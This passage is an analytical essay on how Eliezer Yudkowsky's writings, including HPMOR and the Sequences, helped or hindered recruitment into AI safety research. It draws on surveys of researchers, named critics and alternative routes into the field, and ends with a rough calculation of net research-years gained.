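Field argues that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. People more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the problem.

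About 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks, so some must have held both views. These researchers accept the problem as legitimate but would still consider Yudkowsky an alarmist.

### Surveys of extreme risk

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. It also reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject, asked nearly the same question before it began, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from self-selection, which would also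 skew a poll of Yudkowsky's readers.

A median of 5 per cent is far below Yudkowsky's own estimate, but high for people who supposedly regard the idea as science fiction. In the 2016 survey, half the respondents had already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 per cent or more. So a year after HPMOR ended, many conference authors who had little to do with the rationalists thought there was at least a small chance of such an outcome.

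Few AI researchers name existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, when they can name any worry they like. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked thousands of them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 per cent, and 5.1 per cent named hype. One respondent said the real concern was stupider AI in human hands, not the killer computers of films.

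These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The question about one worry measures priorities, so researchers could rank the problem low without rejecting it. The answers are also more than two years old, and opinions in the field have shifted quickly.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. These estimates sound closer to Yudkowsky's view than they are, because the threshold for a catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, far short of everyone dying. An expert could expect several such catastrophes and still think Yudkowsky was wrong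 about AI.

### What named researchers have said

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is among the most prominent opponents of Yudkowsky's view. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at less than 1 per cent and has called people who warn of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers". He has also questioned their standing, saying that the people terrified of AGI are rarely the ones who build AI models, a description that fits Yudkowsky well.

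But LeCun also criticizes people who do build AI. According to The Decoder, he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic a "doomer" and said that Amodei was either dishonest or had a huge superiority complex. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, have both warned since 2023 that AI could escape human control, but they didn't change his mind either. LeCun probably dismisses the people who give these warnings because he disagrees with what they say.

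David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, has been much friendlier. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he called himself a hanger-on to the AI safety world and said its members had raised his expectations of "what a human life can look like". He was impressed by how honest they were with themselves. Comparing his worries with Yudkowsky's, he said he was also worried about governments and other institutions running out of control. He had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI.

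Duvenaud remembered E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* as a turning point. The book made reasoning under uncertainty look simple and unified, much as Yudkowsky's essays do. Duvenaud didn't say that he had read the Sequences, and he may have liked the rationalists because he already thought as they did.

He also saw an advantage in the field's low standing. He argued that researchers do a field's best work just before it becomes prestigious, when they are there for the problem and have little else to gain. Once a field is respectable, it attracts people who don't mind spending years on pointless questions. By this reasoning, a strange reputation helped by keeping careerists out. It would also have kept out good researchers who needed to publish. Hobbhahn met many of these, and they knew that colleagues often regarded safety work as "not serious" and that moving into it could lose them a post.

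Other academics have treated Yudkowsky or his circle with respect. Russell and Norvig discuss his 2008 proposal in their textbook. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the rationalists after a 2021 New York Times article about Scott Alexander. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's main point to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed, in the sense that people who learn to think for themselves will sometimes think bad things, but considered the benefit worth the risk.

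### Readers who disliked HPMOR

The harshest detailed review of HPMOR is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* by the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, who gave the story 1.5 stars out of 5. The review praises the pace of the action scenes and some clever changes to Rowling's plot. But su3su2u1, who had taught undergraduates and knew physics well, thought most of the science was wrong.

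In an early scene, Harry protests that Professor McGonagall violated the conservation of energy by turning into a cat. He says that breaking this law would destroy a principle of quantum mechanics and allow signals faster than light. su3su2u1 replies that energy is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time, and that the quantum principle, which keeps probabilities adding up properly, can hold without it. Harry had also just watched her levitate his father, which breaks the same law, and had found it an anticlimax. The reviewer concludes that when Yudkowsky writes about subjects he hasn't studied, he gives "actual subject matter experts a headache".

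The scene probably shows teenagers that physics is exciting, which could explain why the chapter won over young readers. But physicists see that Yudkowsky was careless, and specialists who find a mistake in their own subject have some reason to doubt him on AI as well. That could be why the chapter also lowered his standing with established scientists.

su3su2u1 also disagrees with admirers such as Alex Turner about what the story teaches. Turner valued watching Harry test his guesses. The reviewer thought that Harry usually just looked at something, thought hard and knew the answer. Other complaints were about the characters. Harry treats less clever people as background figures in a game, the story dismisses Ron as useless, and Hermione ends up more or less as Harry's assistant. Readers who identified with a brilliant boy might find all this thrilling, but others would see only what su3su2u1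 called nerd elitism.

The review also criticizes Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. su3su2u1 urged readers not to donate to it, saying, without giving a count, that in more than a decade it had published fewer peer-reviewed papers than an average physics student does in graduate school. Academics make this sort of comparison, and MIRI had little to say in reply because it preferred to publish online. Nobody has established who su3su2u1 was, so the review can't represent the opinion of machine learning researchers, but it does show that some scientifically trained people read a great deal of Yudkowsky and thought less of him afterward.

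### The community as an obstacle

Some people who could tolerate the writings may have been put off by the community. Ellen Huet's report of alleged abuse and Jessica Taylor's account of her fear gave outsiders a reason to keep away that was unrelated to AI. It is unknown how many people kept away for that reason. Sonia Joseph criticised the community but stayed in the field.

Outsiders could also find rationalists uninterested in persuading them. When Gates and Burns published their results, one anonymous reader concluded that persuading people requires considering their goals and tastes, and added that this was not a norm "in rationalist-land". The discussion supported this. One person proposed starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting researchers work out the implications for themselves. Another was alarmed and wanted the community to choose arguments for their truth, whether or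 not they convinced anyone. That rule is admirable in a discussion among friends, but it makes it harder to learn why a professor stopped reading after two pages.

Another commenter objected that the study assumed the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The commenter also found it suspicious how little credit the movement gave to machine learning researchers outside it. Gates responded by recommending the talk about the 97 interviews, which had consisted largely of asking outsiders what they thought. Another reply was that AI researchers and effective altruists might simply have different goals.

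### Who was missing

Yudkowsky's readers were mostly young, technically minded men. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were about twice as likely as women to have first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, at 7.7 against 3.6 per cent. If two thirds of the respondents were men, the share of men among people who came through LessWrong would be

(0.67 × 7.7) / (0.67 × 7.7 + 0.33 × 3.6) ≈ 81%.

That is the same as the share of men among the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. In Gates's interviews the share was 90 per cent. So the writings seem to have been about as bad at reaching women as machine learning was. A field that recruits from both the site and machine learning could easily end up more male than either if each step discourages some of the women who remain.

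O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers from marginalised groups to set different priorities, and found that women were more likely to stress that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI safety research for favouring speculative dangers over immediate harms that affect some groups more than others. A person who cares most about those harms would find few of them discussed in the Sequences, and might reasonably decide that the field was not for them.

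Geography mattered too. More than a fifth of the people Gates interviewed had earned their first degree in China or India, and O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people working in 92 countries. HPMOR had many translations, but the clubs, workshops and jobs that turned readers into researchers were mostly in the United States and Britain. In the 2022 survey of conference authors, those who had studied in North America as undergraduates gave very bad outcomes a higher chance than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. They may have come across Yudkowsky's ideas more often, but they also lived closer to most of the companies building advanced AI.

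### Using the origin against the field

Critics now use the field's connections to discount evidence that seems to support it. When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey results, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described effective altruism and reported critics' view that its preoccupation with future disasters distracted people from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues similarly noted that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and they also objected to treating researchers as forecasters.

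Alignment researchers have had a reputation for taking their ideas from one another, so surveys of outsiders are especially valuable to them. But the people most willing to run such surveys are usually connected with the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods and says that people underrate them because of misunderstandings. Even if the methods are good, critics can still be suspicious of who wrote the questions.

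*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's article on the London survey, uses Yudkowsky as a convenient opponent. It opens with the title of his 2025 book and his nickname, the "guru of the AI apocalypse", then contrasts him with more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam does call him a prominent AI researcher, a description many of his critics would dispute. But a reader could get the impression that anyone worried about extinction follows him, although Hinton and Bengio share the worry.

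Recent criticism also concerns the effect on young people. Fortune (2026) reports LeCun saying that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He advised students to go to college and study what they enjoy. Neel Nanda and Sonia Joseph were reading HPMOR at that age, but LeCun didn't mention the story. These recent critics object to the prediction of extinction and to the people who promote it, and none of them attacks alignment researchers for having read HPMOR.

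### Whether another messenger would have done better

If researchers would have listened to the same case from someone other than Yudkowsky, a good conversation with a polite academic should change some minds. Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. Just over half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent (about 12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a respectable result for interviews of under an hour each. However, none of the 12 had shown interest in doing alignment research during the interview, and a "new action" could be much smaller than a change of field. Gates had no comparison group and didn't test whether researchers would have responded differently to Yudkowsky making the same case.

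Field compared different messengers by giving each respondent one of four texts at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing, but opinions hardly moved after any of the texts, and the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. People also seldom give up a settled opinion after reading for five minutes, whoever the author is.

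Hobbhahn's experience suggests a different obstacle. Most of the academics he met were open to the problem, and many asked how they could help, but even those who thought it very serious rarely changed what they did. They had grants, supervisors and half-finished papers. They were most interested in ways to work on safety without giving up an academic career, preferably on something close to their existing research. Gates's interviewees likewise wanted specific projects that suited their skills. A better messenger could have won the ideas a more respectful hearing, but around 2010 there were few such projects and hardly any jobs.

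The evidence is therefore strongest that researchers disliked the style, including the blog posts, philosophical argument and talk of extinction. There is much less evidence that they rejected the problem because of Yudkowsky, since many had never heard of alignment and those who objected usually gave technical reasons. Whether someone else would have won them over is largely untested. Hobbhahn found the conversations easier in 2022 than three years earlier, and he credited better explanations, more capable AI and the arrival of academics whose work he could cite. He also acknowledged that he might have become better at explaining the problem, or that people might have trusted him more because he was by then a doctoral student.

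## Whether these people would have come anyway

The surveys and personal accounts are strong evidence that Yudkowsky's writings influenced people who now work on AI safety. It is much harder to tell what those people would have done without them. If someone would otherwise have read *Superintelligence* a year later and taken the same job, HPMOR added one year of work to the field, even if that person sincerely credits it with their career choice.

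In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked in a questionnaire whether another event would have had a similar effect if the first had not happened. But it did not use the answers in any of its four measures of influence, so the best remaining evidence is the order in which things happened and a few well-documented lives.

### An almost empty field

When HPMOR began in 2010, a student who wondered whether AI might be dangerous had few other places to look. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that there was still little research on the risks. A panel of the main American AI association had concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. Russell had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of his colleagues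 were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. The idea that advanced machines might harm humanity had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, "usually lacking strong technical credentials".

Russell listed this as one reason researchers did not take the problem seriously. It also means that few people outside the fringe discussed the subject, so a young person who came across the idea at that time probably got it from Yudkowsky or someone close to him.

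David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, started a master's degree there in 2013, in one of the world's best deep learning groups. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls wanting to know why the experts were not worried about human extinction and finding that most had never thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He later told Canada's parliament that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared discussing it would hurt their careers. Students were therefore unlikely to learn about the concern from a supervisor.

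The writings also reached people at a useful age. Open Philanthropy's respondents had typically first encountered these ideas at about 20, and many wished it had been sooner. Only five, about 3 per cent of those who answered the question about the best age, wished it had been later. Someone who learns about alignment at 17 can still choose to study mathematics instead of law, which is easier than giving up a legal career at 30.

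Nate Soares is the best example of a reader who was hard to reach any other way. He was planning to redesign government when he read the Sequences, and nobody else was likely to change his mind that year. Alex Turner saw a 2014 headline about Elon Musk's fear of AI but ignored it. The Sequences convinced him about three years later, which suggests that one introduction to the subject cannot simply replace another, although Turner was also older by then and AI had improved.

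Krueger says that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to go into AI largely because of the risk of extinction, a couple of years after the researcher Owain Evans. If that is even roughly right, the Sequences and HPMOR had led hardly anyone into machine learning by 2012, and the early recruits were mostly doing the mathematics that MIRI wanted. Krueger used to think he was the first, though, so he may have missed others.

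### Alexander's "few billion dollars"

In his September 2025 review, Scott Alexander concludes that HPMOR probably got Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor". In the passage about MIT students, reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he says that hundreds of thousands of people read the story, and he values their work at the pay Sam Altman offers "the average AI genius".

Alexander is half joking and shows no working, but an estimate like this has only three parts:

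value = people recruited × years each one works × yearly pay

If a few billion means $3 billion and a genius earns $1 million a year, HPMOR would have to account for 3,000 years of work, such as 300 people working for ten years each. That is half the roughly 600 technical safety posts that existed in 2025. At $5 million a year, 60 people would be enough, which is believable, but only because the assumed salary is so high.

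AI companies pay such salaries to people who can make their products more capable, so the salaries are weak evidence of what a year of safety research is worth. Donors and employers also paid the researchers, so their labour was free only to Yudkowsky.

The largest problem with Alexander's $3 billion estimate is that it doesn't subtract people who would have come anyway. If three quarters of them would have, the estimate falls to $750 million. If all 300 would have come and HPMOR only brought each of them in a year sooner, it falls to $300 million. Even $300 million would be an enormous return on a free Harry Potter story, so Alexander could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be right that writing it was a good use of Yudkowsky's time.

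### Other ways in

People who finish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word story in which Harry does experiments on magic, tend to like science, computers and large ideas. Many of them would have been interested in AI whatever they read. Turner and Ramana Kumar, for example, were already working on technical doctorates.

Krueger's history shows how such a person could arrive without the writings. When he started at Reed College in 2007, a fan of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic predictions about intelligent machines, convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. In late 2012, he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks and decided within an afternoon to join a deep learning group. He knew that people in "some obscure corners of the internet" were arguing that AI might take over, and he thought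 their arguments were pretty good. But he mainly worried that competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines, much as it had already driven them to buy status symbols and work long hours.

Few people would have stumbled on the right online course in the right year. After 2013, however, they needed less luck.

| Year | New route | People it reached first |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Russell's public warnings, including an article with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark | AI researchers and newspaper readers |
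| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | General readers |
| 2015 | An open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial" | Researchers in companies and universities |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities | Machine learning researchers |
| 2019 | Russell's *Human Compatible* | General readers and AI researchers |
| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Almost everyone |
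| 2023 | Warnings from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Almost everyone |

Russell drafted the open letter and signed it first. According to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), thousands of people followed, including leading AI researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Krueger remembers the topic gaining some legitimacy in machine learning in 2016, thanks to *Concrete Problems* and the first workshop on AI safety at a top conference. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that strangers at conferences stopped mocking him and began politely changing the subject. Effective altruism was also finding new audiences. Rethink Priorities found that 15.2 per cent of the people who joined that movement in 2020 had first heard of it on a podcast.

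In their history of AI existential safety, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone describe the field as maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous academic discipline. A student who would have needed the Sequences to learn about its central problem in 2010 can now find it in a university course.

These dates limit how much time the writings could have saved. Someone who read the Sequences in 2011 and would otherwise have waited for *Superintelligence* gained about three years. If nothing before ChatGPT would have convinced that person, the gain was about 11 years. Someone who read HPMOR in 2021 gained at most a year or two over a friend who first thought about the danger when ChatGPT came out. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who needed a second introduction in about 2020, may have gained nothing from the first.

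Yudkowsky also influenced some of these routes. *Superintelligence* draws on his work. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others, attended the first MIRI research workshop in 2012. The research priorities published with the 2015 letter cited the paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues on systems that do not resist being shut down. If Yudkowsky had never taken an interest in AI, several of these routes might have appeared later or been weaker.

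But these debts are mainly to Yudkowsky's research and institute. If he had done the same research but never written HPMOR, *Superintelligence* would probably still have appeared in 2014. Hinton's course did not depend on anyone reading the Sequences, and neither did ChatGPT, unless Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical to the founding of OpenAI. Russell was interested in the long-term effects of AI before Yudkowsky's institute existed.

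So the writings were hard to replace until about 2014 and became easier to replace every few years after that. Late readers may credit them as warmly as early readers do, but reaching a late reader probably helped the field less than reaching an early one.

### Readers who earned credentials

Yudkowsky's weak standing among established researchers would matter less if his readers had gained the standing he lacked. A teenager who read HPMOR could earn a doctorate, publish at the main conferences and then talk to professors about alignment as a colleague. Turner thought early on that professors and other high-status researchers might be more dismissive but would have more influence, while a friend studying computer science or mathematics might be easier to persuade. Persuading students who later became professors would combine these advantages, but only after ten years or more.

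There is good evidence that readers gained credentials. Turner and Neel Nanda both have publications and have worked at leading AI companies. Documented cases of these readers then changing an established researcher's mind are much harder to find. Both professors Turner approached as a student dismissed the subject.

Christiano is a promising candidate for an example of rationalist influence. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then joined OpenAI and later ran its language model alignment team, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research. He also co-founded the SPARC summer camp. He wrote *Concrete Problems* with people such as Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who were already influential in machine learning. Christiano was clearly close to the rationalists, but that doesn't establish that the Sequences or HPMOR brought him to alignment. His co-authors may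 also have been worried about it before they met him.

The fullest record of someone trying to persuade an established researcher is Krueger's argument with Bengio, who supervised his master's degree. After *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the danger and sent the recording to his research group, along with an article criticising the 2015 open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The exchange grew to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

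Krueger had not entered the field through Yudkowsky's writings, but he used work from Yudkowsky's circle. In his first message he quoted the paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues to show that nobody knew how to build a reliable off switch for an intelligent machine. He also referred his labmates to a series of interviews with AI researchers on LessWrong's wiki. These ideas therefore reached one of the most important laboratories in machine learning through one of its own students.

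Krueger's concerns had little effect on Bengio at the time. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention to this". He soon stopped treating the worry as nonsense, and for years his position was roughly that it was valid but not urgent.

A book by another professor, and then ChatGPT, changed Bengio's mind. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, but still believed the danger was far off. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from between decades and centuries to between 5 and 20 years. At the end of the essay he thanks 15 people,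 including Krueger. Years of argument may have made him readier to change his mind, but he doesn't say so.

Bengio now works on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that research at his organisation, LawZero, has made him very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. His support probably helps the field's reputation more than any HPMOR reader's, and rationalist writings played at most a small, indirect part in winning it.

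Other established researchers also changed their views in response to the machines. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, on leaving Google, said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* also reports that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, represented the company in arguing that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious about its language model GPT-2. He writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he was right about GPT-2 only because it was too incompetent to do harm, and that people who feared later models had been right to worry.

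Russell had the credentials Yudkowsky lacked, and he had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013, but Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers wrote him off as a member of an older school of AI. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun all played down the danger. If a famous professor could not persuade these researchers before the technology improved, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree was probably not the main obstacle. Yudkowsky may still have made Russell's task harder, because Russell's colleagues already associated the idea with the fringe.

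### A rough sum

The gains from recruits and the losses from researchers who stayed away can go into one sum, measured in years of safety research:

net years = R × c × g − P × y

R is the number of recruits, c is the share of them who would not have come otherwise, and g is the number of years each of those people adds. P is the number of established researchers the writings put off, and y is the number of years of safety work each of them would have done.

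Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the following numbers are assumptions. Let R be 60, about a tenth of the technical posts in 2025. That is close to the 11 per cent of respondents in Open Philanthropy's second survey who named Yudkowsky's writing as a main influence, although those respondents were not all AI researchers. Suppose that a quarter of the 60 would not have come otherwise and that each of those 15 people works for eight years. Suppose also that the writings put off ten established researchers who would each have given five years:

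60 × 0.25 × 8 − 10 × 5 = 120 − 50 = 70 years.

On these assumptions, the writings gained the field a net 70 years of research. The net gain would be zero if they had deterred 24 established researchers instead of ten. With ten deterred, it would be zero if only about 10 per cent of the recruits, or six people, would not have entered the field without the writings.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

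| Input | Assumed value | Low to high | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 60 | 30 to 120 | 10 to 190 |
| Share who would not have come otherwise | 25% | 5% to 75% | −26 to 310 |
| Years each of them adds | 8 | 2 to 15 | −20 to 175 |
| Established researchers put off | 10 | 0 to 40 | 120 to −80 |
| Years lost for each | 5 | 1 to 10 | 110 to 20 |

The share of recruits who would not have come otherwise matters most because it is far more uncertain than the number of recruits, though doubling either has the same effect. Someone who believes HPMOR was influential could defend 75 per cent and a sceptic 5 per cent, and neither could prove the other wrong. The dates of the other routes suggest a high share for early readers and a low one for late readers. If 20 of the 60 recruits came early, and half of them needed the writings, that is 10 people. If one in eight of the other 40 also needed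 them, the total is 15, or the 25 per cent assumed here.

The sum leaves out one benefit of the writings, the years gained from people who would otherwise have come later. If the other 45 recruits each started two years sooner than they would have otherwise, that adds 90 years to the 120 from people who would never have come. The break-even number of established researchers then rises from 24 to 42.

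The calculation is too favorable in another respect, because it counts a professor's year as equal to a beginner's, although professors bring students with them. Krueger had seven doctoral students when he taught at Cambridge, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. If each of the ten lost researchers had brought seven students, the loss would be 400 years instead of 50, and the result would fall from 70 to −280. Some of those students would have found another supervisor in the field, so a professor should count for at most about eight times as much as a beginner.

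The number of established researchers the writings put off is therefore almost as important as the share of recruits who would have come anyway. If the writings put off two professors with full groups, the field loses 80 years and the total is still positive, but if they put off three, the total is exactly zero.

Yudkowsky certainly put some people off. In the note that advertised for mathematicians, he admitted that his writing had been bad as well as good for public relations, and a LessWrong reader who had enjoyed HPMOR feared that it made important beliefs look ridiculous by association. But a researcher counts in this sum only if they were ready to spend years on safety and stayed away because of him. Most of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment, and Bengio and Hinton ignored the problem for years for their own reasons. There may be three professors who were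 put off in this way, but nobody has identified any.

The sum also leaves out the readers who went on to build AI, and a single founder among them could outweigh all 60 recruits.
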